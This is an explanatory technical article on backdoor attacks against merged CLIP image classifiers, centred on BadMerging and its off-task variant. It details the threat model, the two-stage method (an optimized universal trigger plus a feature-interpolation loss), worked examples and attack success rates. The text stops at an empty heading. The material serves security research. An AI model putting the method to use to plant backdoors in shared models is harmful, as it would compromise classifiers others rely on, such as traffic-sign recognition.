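# Off-task backdoors in merged models: attacks on classes and capabilities that other contributors supplied

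## How merged CLIP classifiers share classes, and what an off-task backdoor is

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The networks start as copies of a single pre-trained model. Different people fine-tune the copies, each training one further on their own task, and a merged-model creator then adds up the changes. The merged model can do all of the tasks, takes up about as much storage as one of its constituents, and can be built without anyone sharing training data. But it also contains weights from strangers, and a malicious contributor can train a backdoor into a model before sharing it. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the classifier assign an image containing a small pattern, the trigger, to a class the contributor chose in advance.

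In an off-task backdoor attack, the target class comes from a task that somebody else contributed. The attacker may have trained on photographs of fish and furniture, yet the merged model misclassifies traffic signs whenever the trigger is present. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack in *BadMerging*, and Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, credit them with the first study of backdoors in model merging. The experiments use image classifiers built on CLIP, the usual starting point for research on merging vision models. The attack depends on CLIP's unusual way of representing classes.

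### How a CLIP model classifies

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks, an image encoder V and a text encoder T, that turn images and text into vectors of the same length. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that an image's vector is similar to its own caption's vector and dissimilar to those of other captions. Each training step used 32,768 pairs, so every image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

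Classification reuses this matching. Suppose a task has k classes, and C is the list of their names c₁, …, c_k. For an image x the model computes one score per name:

M(x, C) = ( ⟨V(x), T(c₁)⟩, …, ⟨V(x), T(c_k)⟩ )

Here ⟨·,·⟩ stands for cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is largest when they point the same way. The predicted class is the name with the highest score, argmaxᵢ ⟨V(x), T(cᵢ)⟩. To get probabilities, CLIP divides the scores by a number τ, the temperature, and applies a softmax:

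p(cᵢ | x) = exp(⟨V(x), T(cᵢ)⟩/τ) / Σⱼ exp(⟨V(x), T(cⱼ)⟩/τ)

This doesn't change the order of the scores, so it never changes the prediction, but the training loss is computed from probabilities. The input to T is normally a short phrase such as "A photo of a stop sign." instead of the bare name. Radford and colleagues found that this phrasing alone added 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday objects, and that averaging the vectors of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5.

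An ordinary classifier ends in a layer with one learned row of weights per class, and it can output only those classes. In a CLIP model, the text encoder T generates these rows from class names, so anyone can build a classifier for a new list of names without any training. Whoever runs the model therefore decides which answers are possible. If the list contains only the class names of CIFAR100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 everyday categories, the model cannot output "stop sign". But every copy of CLIP can generate the row for "stop sign", even if its owner has never worked with traffic signs.

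Somebody has to supply the class names. GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset used as the standard example of an off-task target, has 43 classes. Radford and colleagues noted that its released version appears to include no English names for them, so its users write their own.

### Why contributors leave the text encoder alone

Without fine-tuning, CLIP is mediocre at many specialised tasks. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) tested it on eight, including recognising car models, textures, handwritten digits, satellite photographs and traffic signs. The smallest version tested, ViT-B/32, averaged 48.3%. Fine-tuning a separate copy on each task raised the average to 90.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet, which served as the control, fell from 63.4% to 48.2%. Keeping one specialist per task avoids this trade-off but requires storing and running eight models,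 which merging is meant to make unnecessary.

In this line of work, fine-tuning changes only the image encoder, and the text encoder stays frozen. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, give three practical reasons. First, the class vectors never change during training, so a contributor can compute them once per task and reuse them. Second, freezing them barely affects accuracy. When they compared frozen class vectors with a learnable final layer on handwritten digits, satellite images and photographs of scenes, with three random seeds each, they found almost no difference. Third, the fine-tuned model can still classify images into any list of names, which a model with a task-specific final layer cannot.

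Merging is another reason to freeze the text encoder. If every contributor freezes the same one, each class name has an identical vector in all the constituent models. Zhang and colleagues explain that this keeps the models' feature spaces from collapsing or conflicting when someone merges them. Zhu and colleagues describe each constituent as a task-specific feature extractor followed by a fixed linear layer, with only the feature extractors differing between models.

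The arrangement also helps an attacker. Someone who has only CIFAR100 can compute T("stop sign") from the public weights, and the merged model will later use the same vector for stop signs, apart from any difference caused by the wording around the class name. The attacker then needs to make triggered images land near that vector, though doing so in a model they don't control is a separate problem. If contributors trained their own final layers, there would be no stop-sign vector until the traffic-sign contributor made one, and an outsider would not know which vector to aim for.

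### Merging as a weighted sum

Let θ_pre be the pre-trained weights and θᵢ the weights after contributor i has fine-tuned them. The task vector is the difference, taken weight by weight:

Δθᵢ = θᵢ − θ_pre

The merged model adds a weighted sum of the task vectors back to the starting point:

θ_merged = θ_pre + λ₁Δθ₁ + … + λₙΔθₙ

Each λᵢ is a merging coefficient, normally between 0 and 1. With a single task vector and λ = 1, the formula gives back the fine-tuned model.

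It is a little surprising that adding task vectors works, since a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to each other), and they speculate that this is why adding them causes so little interference. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between different tasks. Vectors for related tasks overlap more, such as those for two sets of satellite images, or those for two digit datasets and GTSRB, presumably because speed-limit signs have digits on them. When Ilharco and colleagues added task vectors in pairs, the merged model kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and with all eight it kept 91.2%.

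Merging methods differ mainly in how they set the coefficients. Task Arithmetic uses one coefficient for all task vectors. Ilharco and colleagues, who proposed the method, chose it on held-out data, while Zhang and colleagues fix it at 0.3 however many models there are. Ties-Merging also scales by 0.3, but first reduces interference between the task vectors by dropping the smallest changes, choosing one sign for each weight, and combining only the changes that have that sign. RegMean solves a least-squares problem at each layer to find the combination whose outputs stay closest to those of the individual models, so its coefficients are matrices computed from the layers' activations. AdaMerging learns a separate coefficient for every task vector at every layer by minimizing the entropy of the merged model's predictions on unlabeled images, which makes the predictions more confident. Surgery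 adds a small module to a merged model to correct the bias that merging introduces into its features. It also uses unlabeled images, and Zhang and colleagues apply it on top of AdaMerging.

The choice of merging method makes a real difference to the merged model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues merged models for six tasks (CIFAR100, car models, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets), on which the pre-trained CLIP averaged 59.1%. Ties-Merging reached 75.0%, Task Arithmetic 76.5%, RegMean 77.5%, AdaMerging 82.7% and Surgery 84.5%. A creator therefore has good reason to try several methods, and a contributor cannot tell in advance which will perform best or how heavily it will weight each task vector.

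### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoored classifier behaves normally on ordinary inputs and outputs a class of the attacker's choosing, the target class, on inputs that carry the trigger. In most of this research the trigger is a small patch at a fixed place in the image. Formally it has two parts, a mask m, which is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern δ, which holds the patch's pixel values. Applying the trigger t = (m, δ) to an image x means overwriting the masked pixels:

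x ⊕ t = m ⊙ δ + (1 − m) ⊙ x

where ⊙ is multiplication pixel by pixel. Zhang and colleagues use images of 224 by 224 pixels and let the patch cover 1% of the area when they attack the attacker's own task and 1.5% when they attack someone else's, which they consider harder. The larger patch has the area of a square about 27 pixels wide. BadNets, the classic attack of 2017, stamps an arbitrary pattern on some of the training images, changes their labels to the target class and trains as usual. Later attacks, including the ones on merged models, optimize the pattern as well.

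The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on images without a trigger, averaged here over all the merged tasks. Zhang and colleagues measure clean accuracy twice, once for a merge of only benign models and once for the same merge with the attacker's model included, and call the second "backdoored accuracy". The two accuracies must be almost equal for the attack to go unnoticed by the merged model's creator.

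Success rates from different papers may not be comparable, because the test images can come from different tasks. Zhang and colleagues take them from the target task, the one on which the attacker wants triggered images to be misclassified. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) takes them from the adversary task, the one on which the attacker's model was trained. That definition suits the attacks the paper studies, but it doesn't measure how well an attack works on other contributors' tasks.

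### The stop sign that the attacker never trained on

In the running example of *BadMerging*, the attacker contributes a model fine-tuned on CIFAR100, and others contribute models for other tasks, including GTSRB. If the attacker wants triggered CIFAR100 images to be classified as "aquarium fish", a CIFAR100 class, the attack is on-task because the target task and the adversary task are the same. If the attacker chooses "stop sign" instead, the target task is GTSRB and the attack is off-task. The merged model then classifies an ordinary 120 km/h sign correctly, but classifies the same sign as a stop sign when the trigger is on it. CIFAR100 has no class for stop signs, and the attacker's training data need not include any of the speed-limit signs that the merged model misclassifies.

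The off-task attacker picks a class rather than a task, and the target task is any task whose list of class names includes it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with "Acura RL", a car model from the dataset Cars196. They built four artificial tasks, each containing "Acura RL" among classes drawn at random from unrelated datasets, and merged in an honest model for each. The same backdoored contribution had success rates above 95% on all four. On a task whose list lacks the target class, the backdoor cannot produce that label, but the trigger may still shift an image's vector enough to change the answer to another class.

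Off-task attacks are possible only when the constituent models have different tasks. People also merge models fine-tuned on the same dataset to get one that performs somewhat better on it, and every attack on such a merge is on-task. Pawlak and colleagues focus on this case, where they consider a durable backdoor harder to build.

### What the attacker controls and knows

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways in. The attacker can publish a backdoored model on an open platform, show that it is the most accurate one available for its task, and wait for someone to download it. Or several organizations agree to pool models trained on their private data, and one of them cheats. Either way the attacker contributes a single model, and all the other contributors are honest. Separating the attacker's term from the rest gives

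θ_merged = θ_pre + Σ_{i≠adv} λᵢΔθᵢ + λ_adv Δθ_adv

The attacker chooses only Δθ_adv and the trigger. They have the pre-trained weights, as every contributor does, and a dataset for the adversary task. They do not know the other tasks, the creator's merging method, or any of the coefficients, including the one for their own task vector. Zhu and colleagues split that vector into one part for the legitimate skill and another for the backdoor. The formula multiplies both parts by the same λ_adv, so a small coefficient shrinks the backdoor along with the skill.

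For an off-task attack, the attacker also knows the name of the target class and has a few reference images of it, five by default in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They have no names or images of the target task's other classes. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which adapts the attack for people whose computing resources limit them to a lightweight form of fine-tuning, assumes the same knowledge. An attacker who wants GTSRB images to be classified as "stop" needs a few pictures of that sign and nothing else from the dataset. Finding five pictures of a stop sign or an Acura online takes about a minute. Getting the trigger onto an input once the merged model is in use is a separate problem whose difficulty depends on the application.

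The attacker wants the merged model to assign triggered images from the target task to the target class. The contributed model must also be about as accurate on its own task as an honest one, or nobody will merge it, and the merged model must do about as well on every task as it would have without the backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues, who extend the threat model to the defender's side, assume that the creator controls the merging method and the coefficients but cannot see how contributors trained their models and does not know whether any of those models has a backdoor.

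The attack requires slightly more than "no knowledge of the other tasks" suggests. First, the attacker and all the other contributors must have started from the same pre-trained model. Pawlak and colleagues call full access to that model's weights the root of the problem, because an attacker can search them for patterns that already push images toward a chosen class. This condition is easy to meet, since merging mostly requires a shared starting model anyway. Ilharco and colleagues combined only models with a common starting point in their experiments, and such models are plentiful. When they wrote their paper, they counted more than 3,000 on the sharing platform Hugging Face that descended from one version of the language model BERT.

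Freezing the text encoder is only a convention, but almost all published work on merging CLIP models follows it, so an attacker can reasonably assume that the encoder is frozen.

The guess about the class is the weaker assumption, because the backdoor has no effect if nobody uses the merged model to recognize stop signs. An attacker can reduce this risk by choosing a common class or planting several backdoors at once. When Zhang and colleagues put between 5 and 15 backdoors in one model, with targets from the attacker's own task and from other people's tasks, the average success rate fell only from 98.8% to 96.5%. The formal setup also takes the target class from the target task's list, so the attacker knows the exact wording of its name. A creator who had to write their own names for GTSRB might have used "stop" or "red octagonal stop sign", and each of these has a somewhat different vector.

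### Earlier attacks on classes outside the attacker's task

The idea of attacking a class that the attacker's own model lacks predates model merging. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, developed it for transfer learning, where a company downloads a large "teacher" model, freezes most of its layers and trains the last few on its own data to get a "student". They called the result a latent backdoor. In their example, an attacker takes a face-recognition teacher that hasn't learned Elon Musk's face and trains it to produce internal features like Musk's for anyone with a certain tattoo. The backdoor stays inactive until someone, such as Tesla, trains a student with Musk among its classes, which connects those features to his name.

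The attacker first retrains the teacher on a task that temporarily includes the target class, then optimizes a trigger that makes other images look like that class at some internal layer K, and then adjusts the weights to strengthen the resemblance. The training loss has two terms,

ℓ(F(x), y) + μ · D(F_K(x ⊕ t), φ)

where F is the teacher, F_K its output at layer K, y the correct label, φ a typical feature vector of the target class, D a measure of distance and μ the balance between the terms. The first term preserves normal accuracy, and the second pulls triggered images toward the target class's features. Finally the attacker puts the original last layer back, which removes the target class from the list of outputs. Scanning the teacher's labels for a backdoor then turns up nothing.

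One of Yao and colleagues' experiments comes close to the stop-sign case. The teacher classified German traffic signs (GTSRB again) and the student American ones. With 50 images of the target sign, triggered images reached the target class 100% of the time, and the student's accuracy was 85.6%, against 84.7% with a clean teacher. The attack also succeeded 100% of the time on faces and irises, and 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits. With only one image of the target, the average success rate fell to between 46.6% for digits and 92.4% for faces. On traffic signs, random patterns used in place of an optimized trigger succeeded less than 20% of the time. The attack is limited by its dependence on frozen layers, because the attacker has to plant the backdoor in layers that the student's owner will not retrain, and can only recommend which ones those should be. Of the four defenses Yao and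 colleagues tried, only retraining more layers worked, and it could reduce accuracy somewhat.

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, applied the attack to general-purpose image encoders, including CLIP's. Their attacker picks one or more pairs of a task and a class (traffic signs and "stop sign" is their example too), chooses a trigger for each, and collects at least one picture of the class from the internet. These "reference inputs" are an earlier form of the reference images in *BadMerging*. Using additional unlabeled images, the attacker then trains the encoder so that triggered images get nearly the same vectors as the reference inputs, while the reference inputs and clean images keep roughly the vectors they had before. Any classifier later built on the encoder inherits the backdoor. The attack had a 99% success rate with an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10, a ten-class relative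 of CIFAR100, and a classifier for GTSRB. In most of their experiments, clean accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point.

Jia and colleagues presented this as an advance over latent backdoors, which they said would require a large labeled dataset for both the target class and the other classes of the target task in their setting. Yao and colleagues had needed less data than that. For faces, four pictures of each non-target person were enough for 100% success, and these people did not have to be among the student's classes. Using reference inputs still reduces the labeled data required, because the attacker needs no labels beyond the target class.

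Both attacks assume that the victim builds on the attacker's network and leaves the important part of it unchanged, which isn't true in merging. The creator of a merged model multiplies the attacker's task vector by something like 0.3 and adds several other people's task vectors. This changes weights throughout the image encoder, so no set of image layers stays as the attacker left it. One of the other task vectors also comes from someone who trained specifically to tell stop signs from speed limits. Attackers in federated learning, where many parties train one model together over a network, also control only a share of the result, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they typically know the task and see what the honest parties send in. A contributor to a merge uploads one file and learns nothing more about the merge.

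Merging also widens the set of victims. Latent backdoors and BadEncoder affect people who chose the attacker's network as the foundation for the task under attack. A merged-model creator may want the attacker's model only for its CIFAR100 accuracy and take the traffic-sign model from a trustworthy source, but the attack still causes errors on traffic signs. The attacker also knows the class vectors before the attack begins, whereas Yao and colleagues' attacker had to wait for a student model to learn the target class. Because the attacker can't control λ_adv, Zhang and colleagues use a two-stage design. They start with a trigger that already has some effect on the pre-trained model, then reinforce that effect through fine-tuning.

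## How the two-stage attack survives merging on the attacker's own task

Most backdoors don't survive merging. Zhang and colleagues used BadNets to plant one in a CIFAR100 model, with "aquarium fish" as the target class, and the model assigned 100% of triggered test images to that class. After they merged it with five clean models by Task Arithmetic, the success rate was 4.99%. With the other four merging methods, it was between 1.2% and 3.8%. The success rates of two later attacks also fell under Task Arithmetic, from 89.5% to 0.7% for Label-Consistent and from 100% to 8.4% for TrojanNN. Only Dynamic Backdoor, which optimizes its trigger while fine-tuning the model, kept a noticeable effect, with a success rate of 20.9%.

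These were all on-task attacks, which should be the easy case because the attacker has the training images and knows every class name. BadMerging gets close to 100% in the same setting. Its off-task version uses the same two stages, which are easiest to understand on the attacker's own task.

### Why merging weakens a backdoor

An ordinary attacker trains the backdoor to work in the model they contribute. The merged-model creator then multiplies that model's task vector by a coefficient, λ_adv, of around 0.3. Zhang and colleagues plotted the features of triggered images, meaning the vectors that the image encoder outputs, for merged models with different values of λ_adv. At λ_adv = 1, the features formed a tight cluster inside the target class. As λ_adv fell, each image's features moved fairly steadily out of the cluster to a position that reflected what the image showed.

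A little algebra shows why the two extremes matter. Write θ_rest for the merged model without the attacker's contribution, θ_pre + Σ_{i≠adv} λᵢΔθᵢ. Then

θ_merged = θ_rest + λ_adv Δθ_adv = (1 − λ_adv) θ_rest + λ_adv (θ_rest + Δθ_adv)

The coefficient therefore sets the merged model's position on a straight line in weight space between a model with no backdoor and a model with the attacker's task vector at full strength. Zhang and colleagues approximate the second model by the one the attacker contributed, because the honest contributors' task vectors come from training that never linked the trigger to any class. An ordinary backdoor works only near the full-strength end, but merging methods mostly use coefficients near the other end, where the tasks interfere less.

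Pawlak and colleagues isolated the same effect by subtracting a clean fine-tuned model from a backdoored one trained on the same task, which gives what they call a backdoor vector. When they added this vector to the clean model at increasing strength, accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same while the attack success rate rose steeply. A merge creator who picks a small coefficient can therefore remove most of a backdoor by accident.

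### Stage one: a trigger that works at coefficient zero

BadMerging is designed to make the trigger work at both ends of the line, in the hope that it will then work everywhere between them. At λ_adv = 0 none of the attacker's weights remain, so the only thing left to adjust is the trigger. The attacker looks for a patch that pushes images toward the target class even in a model without a backdoor:

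minimize over t: Σₓ CE( M_rest(x ⊕ t, C), c )

Here M_rest is the model with weights θ_rest, C is the list of class names and c is the target class. CE is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to c. The technique adjusts the patch's pixels in small steps that raise this probability. The result is a universal trigger, one pattern that works on many images. The technique comes from 2017 research on "adversarial patches", printed stickers that make classifiers misidentify whatever is next to them.

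The attacker doesn't have θ_rest, because it contains other people's task vectors, so Zhang and colleagues use the pre-trained model instead. They argue that task vectors for different tasks are nearly orthogonal, so the honest ones should have little effect on how the model treats CIFAR100 images. When they gave the attacker the honest task vectors and reran the whole attack, its success rate under Task Arithmetic rose only from 98.14% to 100%.

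Pawlak and colleagues call a trigger of this kind inherent, because it exploits a weakness the shared pre-trained model already has. They contrast it with an injected trigger, such as the fixed pattern in BadNets, which has no particular effect until someone trains a model to respond to it. The distinction explains some of the differences between the older attacks. Dynamic Backdoor did best among them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest its optimized trigger already had some effect at λ_adv = 0.

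### Stage two: fine-tuning with mixed features

The attacker now fine-tunes the model on the adversary task with the trigger held fixed. The loss has two parts, averaged over the training images x with correct labels y:

CE( M_adv(x, C), y ) + w · L_BD(x, c, t)

The first part of the loss trains the legitimate skill, the second part, L_BD, trains the backdoor, and the weight w balances them. Zhang and colleagues use w = 5. The attack is weaker when w is below about 5, and raising w further doesn't change the success rate or the clean accuracy much.

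The obvious choice for L_BD is the cross-entropy of the backdoored model's own answer on the triggered image. This would take care of λ_adv = 1 and leave everything between 0 and 1 to chance. The paper's main technical contribution is a replacement, the feature-interpolation loss, which mixes the features of the backdoored model with those of the pre-trained one:

F = p · V_adv(x ⊕ t) + (1 − p) · V_pre(x ⊕ t)

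L_BD(x, c, t) = CE( (⟨F, T(c₁)⟩, …, ⟨F, T(c_k)⟩), c )

At every training step the attacker draws a new p at random between 0.1 and 1. V_pre stays fixed and only V_adv learns. The number p stands in for the merging coefficient that the attacker doesn't know, so the training imitates many possible merges without performing any of them. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has the two weights the other way round, with p on the pre-trained features. If p has the same range there, the backdoored share runs from 0 to 0.9 instead of from 0.1 to 1, which covers nearly the same mixtures. The equation is the version that matches the paper's explanation.)

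In practice, the mixing requires a larger margin, meaning the target class's score minus that of its strongest rival. Plain cross-entropy is already low once the backdoored model puts the target class clearly ahead, so further training does little to widen the gap. With the feature-interpolation loss, the target class must also win when the backdoored features make up only a third or a tenth of the mixture. To achieve this, the backdoored model must favor the target much more strongly than it would need to without mixing.

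### A worked example in two dimensions

For example, suppose there are two classes and each feature vector has two entries. The target class's text vector is (1, 0) and the true class's is (0, 1), so the first entry is the target's score and the second is the true class's score. These scores are dot products. Cosine similarity would divide both by the length of the feature vector, which doesn't change their order. Suppose also that a merged model's features are an exact mixture of those at the two ends of the line.

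With an ordinary backdoor, the trigger has almost no effect on the pre-trained model, and the triggered image has features (0.2, 0.9) there. In the backdoored model it has features (1, 0). At merging coefficient λ the mixture is

λ(1, 0) + (1 − λ)(0.2, 0.9) = (0.2 + 0.8λ, 0.9 − 0.9λ)

The target class wins only if 0.2 + 0.8λ is greater than 0.9 − 0.9λ, which means λ > 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41. With Task Arithmetic's λ of 0.3, the features are (0.44, 0.63), so the merged model classifies this image correctly even though the backdoor worked perfectly before merging.

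Training harder doesn't solve the problem. The target class trails by 0.7 in the pre-trained model, and at λ = 0.3 this deficit is weighted by 1 − λ = 0.7, which gives 0.49. To outweigh it, the backdoored model would need a margin above 0.49/0.3, or 1.63, but the largest possible margin for features of length one is √2, about 1.41. An attacker could exceed this limit only by making the triggered features longer, since length affects the mix but not cosine similarity.

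If the universal trigger moves the pre-trained features from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.7, 0.5), the mixture becomes (0.7 + 0.3λ, 0.5 − 0.5λ), and the model predicts the target class at every coefficient λ from 0 to 1.

The trigger alone would not be enough, however. Suppose the attacker optimizes it and then fine-tunes without any backdoor training. Fine-tuning on CIFAR100 makes the model better at recognizing what CIFAR100 images show, and it might give the triggered image features of (0, 1), as if the patch weren't there. At λ = 0.3 the mixture is (0.49, 0.65), so the merged model predicts the true class again. The attack would then work only for coefficients below about 0.17.

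The feature-interpolation loss matters most for images on which the trigger falls slightly short. For example, an image might have pre-trained features of (0.5, 0.6), so that the target narrowly loses. If training with plain cross-entropy stops at (0.8, 0.6) in the backdoored model, where the target is well ahead, the mixture at 0.3 is (0.59, 0.60) and the attack narrowly fails. If training continues to (1, 0), the mixture is (0.65, 0.42) and the attack succeeds.

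Real CLIP features have hundreds of entries, CIFAR100 has 99 rival classes, and the text vectors of similar classes are far from perpendicular. The margins therefore differ, but the arithmetic is the same for each rival class.

### Is a curved class boundary to blame?

Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for needing the feature-interpolation loss. They found that with plain cross-entropy, some triggered images were still classified as non-target classes at intermediate coefficients, which they attribute to the target class's non-linear decision boundary. Their illustration shows an image whose features lie inside the target region when λ_adv is 0 or 1 but outside it when λ_adv is 0.3.

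For exact mixtures this can't happen. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor anyone building on their attack seems to have made the argument, but it follows directly from how a CLIP model classifies. Scale the text vectors to length one, as cosine similarity does. A feature vector F belongs to the target class c when, for every other class cⱼ,

F · ( T(c) − T(cⱼ) ) > 0

The text vectors are frozen, so each of these conditions puts F on one side of a flat plane through the origin. The target region is where all the conditions hold at once, which makes it a convex cone. If F₀ and F₁ both satisfy a condition, then so does any mixture of them, because

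( pF₁ + (1 − p)F₀ ) · d = p(F₁ · d) + (1 − p)(F₀ · d)

for any fixed vector d, and the right-hand side is a weighted average of two positive numbers. With 100 classes the region can have up to 99 faces, so its surface isn't one flat plane, and a two-dimensional picture may well make it look curved. But a convex region has no dents, and a straight path between two points inside it cannot leave it.

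So when an attack fails at an intermediate coefficient, either at least one end of the line was outside the target region, as in the near miss above, or the features did not follow a straight path between the ends. The attacker checks both ends only approximately, using the pre-trained model in place of θ_rest and the contributed model in place of θ_rest + Δθ_adv, so an image that passes these checks can still fail with the actual weights.

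This changes the explanation for the feature-interpolation loss, but the loss is still just as useful. A large margin at λ_adv = 1 compensates for a small deficit at λ_adv = 0 and leaves some slack if the path between them is not straight.

### How straight the path is

For models fine-tuned from the same starting point, averaging two sets of weights comes close to averaging the features they produce. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, named this property cross-task linearity. If θᵢ and θⱼ are two such models and f^(ℓ) is the output of layer ℓ, then

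f^(ℓ)( αθᵢ + (1 − α)θⱼ ) ≈ α f^(ℓ)(θᵢ) + (1 − α) f^(ℓ)(θⱼ)

for every layer and every α between 0 and 1.

They tested this by averaging the weights of two models, running test images through the merged model, and comparing its features with the average of the two models' features. The merged and averaged features had almost the same direction and length. As a control, they compared the original models' features with each other and found clear differences, so the agreement wasn't just because fine-tuning had changed very little. The agreement also held when they added pairs of task vectors, as Task Arithmetic does, using vision models that Ilharco and colleagues had released. *SyMerge* (2024) repeated the check on ViT-B/32, the encoder that Zhang and colleagues use by default. It paired a model for scene photographs with models for seven other tasks and found high cosine similarity at all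 coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9.

Much of this seems to come from pre-training. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, features mixed more linearly when pre-training was longer and when the fine-tuning data resembled the pre-training data. The similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made hardly any difference, which helps an attacker who doesn't know what the other contributors are working on.

There is also a bound on how far the path can bend. Zhou and colleagues derived one that includes an error term for higher-order effects, and Zhu and colleagues proved a cleaner version that limits the curvature along the whole line:

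‖ f(θ(α)) − (1 − α) f(θᵢ) − α f(θⱼ) ‖ ≤ α(1 − α) · κ · ‖θⱼ − θᵢ‖² / 2

Here θ(α) = (1 − α)θᵢ + αθⱼ, and κ is the largest curvature on the line, measured by the norm of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. The deviation is zero at both ends. The factor α(1 − α)/2 peaks at 0.125 when α = 0.5. At Task Arithmetic's coefficient of 0.3, it is 0.105, which is close to the maximum.

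Applied to the attacker's line, the bound shows exactly what a margin is for. The two ends differ by Δθ_adv, so the distance in the formula is the length of the attacker's own task vector. Let m₀ and m₁ be the target class's lead over some rival at λ_adv = 0 and λ_adv = 1, computed as dot products with the features before anything rescales them. The target is sure to beat that rival at coefficient λ if

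(1 − λ)m₀ + λm₁ > λ(1 − λ) · κ · ‖Δθ_adv‖² / 2

Stage one raises m₀, and the feature-interpolation loss raises m₁. In the worked example with the universal trigger, m₀ is 0.2 and m₁ is 1, so the left side is 0.44 at λ = 0.3. If m₀ and m₁ were only 0.02 and 0.2, the left side would be 0.074, and a bend one-sixth as large could undo the attack. The inequality is only a guide to which quantities matter, since nobody has measured κ for triggered images in this setting. It also assumes a single coefficient for the whole task vector. RegMean and AdaMerging choose coefficients layer by layer, so the merged model no longer lies on the straight line.

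A high average similarity doesn't guarantee that the class stays the same, either. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) traces the harmful interference in merged models to the small part of the features that linear mixing fails to predict, and finds that the harm depends on the direction of that part rather than its size. This makes sense for a classifier, because a small shift toward a class boundary can change the answer, while a shift of the same size parallel to the boundary is harmless.

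Backdoor training could also reduce the linearity it depends on. Zhou and colleagues tested linearity in ordinary models on ordinary images. The closest evidence on backdoored merges comes from Zhu and colleagues, who checked the line between a backdoored merged model and a second model they were training as part of a defense. At first the features mixed linearly along the entire line. After they optimized the second model with a loss that also used mixed features, they did so only for coefficients between about 0.6 and 1. Training on predicted mixtures evidently doesn't ensure that the predictions stay accurate, and the attacker's second stage might have a similar side effect.

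When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker the honest task vectors, and with them the exact model at λ_adv = 0, the remaining 1.9% of failures disappeared. This hints that failures more often happen because images miss the target region at that end than because the path bends out of the region, since better knowledge of the end point would have helped less with bending. But this is a single experiment with one merging method, and the better end point would also have improved the mixtures used in training.

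### How well it works

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, from Zhang and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR100 as both the adversary and target task. Each merge combines six models.

| Attack | Before merging | Task Arithmetic | Ties-Merging | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.9 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 28.3 | 16.0 |
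| Universal trigger only | 0.5 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 42.2 | 23.2 | 11.5 |
| Feature-interpolation loss only | 100 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| BadMerging (both) | 100 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 |

The full attack succeeded between 96.7% and 99.5% of the time, with little difference between merging methods. When the adversary task was ImageNet100, a set of 100 everyday categories, all five success rates were above 99.8%. The backdoor never lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 0.12 percentage points in any of these merges.

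Each stage is weak without the other. The universal trigger alone succeeds only 0.5% of the time on a model fine-tuned honestly on CIFAR100. In the merged model it reaches 18.2% under Task Arithmetic, although the same kind of trigger succeeds 96.4% of the time if the merge contains no CIFAR100 model. Honest fine-tuning on the target task evidently makes the encoder insensitive to the patch, as in the worked example. Stage two therefore has to plant a backdoor and also stop the attacker's own training from cancelling the trigger.

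The feature-interpolation loss alone produces a perfect backdoor before merging but a poor one afterwards, as the example predicts. For a mixture with only 10% backdoored features to reach the target class, the backdoored model's margin must be more than nine times the pre-trained model's deficit. With a deficit of 0.7, the margin would have to exceed 6.3, which is far more than the model can achieve. The loss can increase a positive margin or overcome a small deficit, but it can't compensate for a trigger that has no effect on the pre-trained model.

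The two partial attacks also work best with different merging methods. The trigger alone works best with Ties-Merging and RegMean, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to these methods producing merged models closer to the pre-trained weights. The loss alone works best with Task Arithmetic, as do most of the older attacks. Using both therefore helps the attacker whichever method the merged model's creator chooses.

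Zhang and colleagues found that training with the feature-interpolation loss gave a universal trigger higher success rates than plain cross-entropy throughout, with the widest gap on ViT-L/14, the largest encoder they tested. On that encoder, cross-entropy did badly, while the full on-task attack succeeded between 94.5% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the merging method. They suspect that the larger model is inherently better at classifying triggered images correctly. If so, the trigger fails on more images at λ_adv = 0, and the extra margin has more failures to overcome.

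Adding honest contributors weakens the attack a little. Under Task Arithmetic the success rate was 100% with two models, 99.9% with four, 98.1% with six and 92.5% with eight. θ_rest moves further from the pre-trained model with every added task vector, while the attacker's coefficient stays at 0.3, so the drop isn't due to simple dilution. *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a related effect in honest merges, where tasks interfered with one another considerably more when all of them were merged than when two were. Other changes made less difference. Two other sets of six tasks gave 99.5% and 96.3%, and the target classes "bear" and "orchid" both gave 99.9% or better. A version that replaced the patch with an almost invisible change to the image succeeded at least 94.5% of the time, against 20.3% at best for the strongest older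 attack of that type.

### Merging many models of the same task

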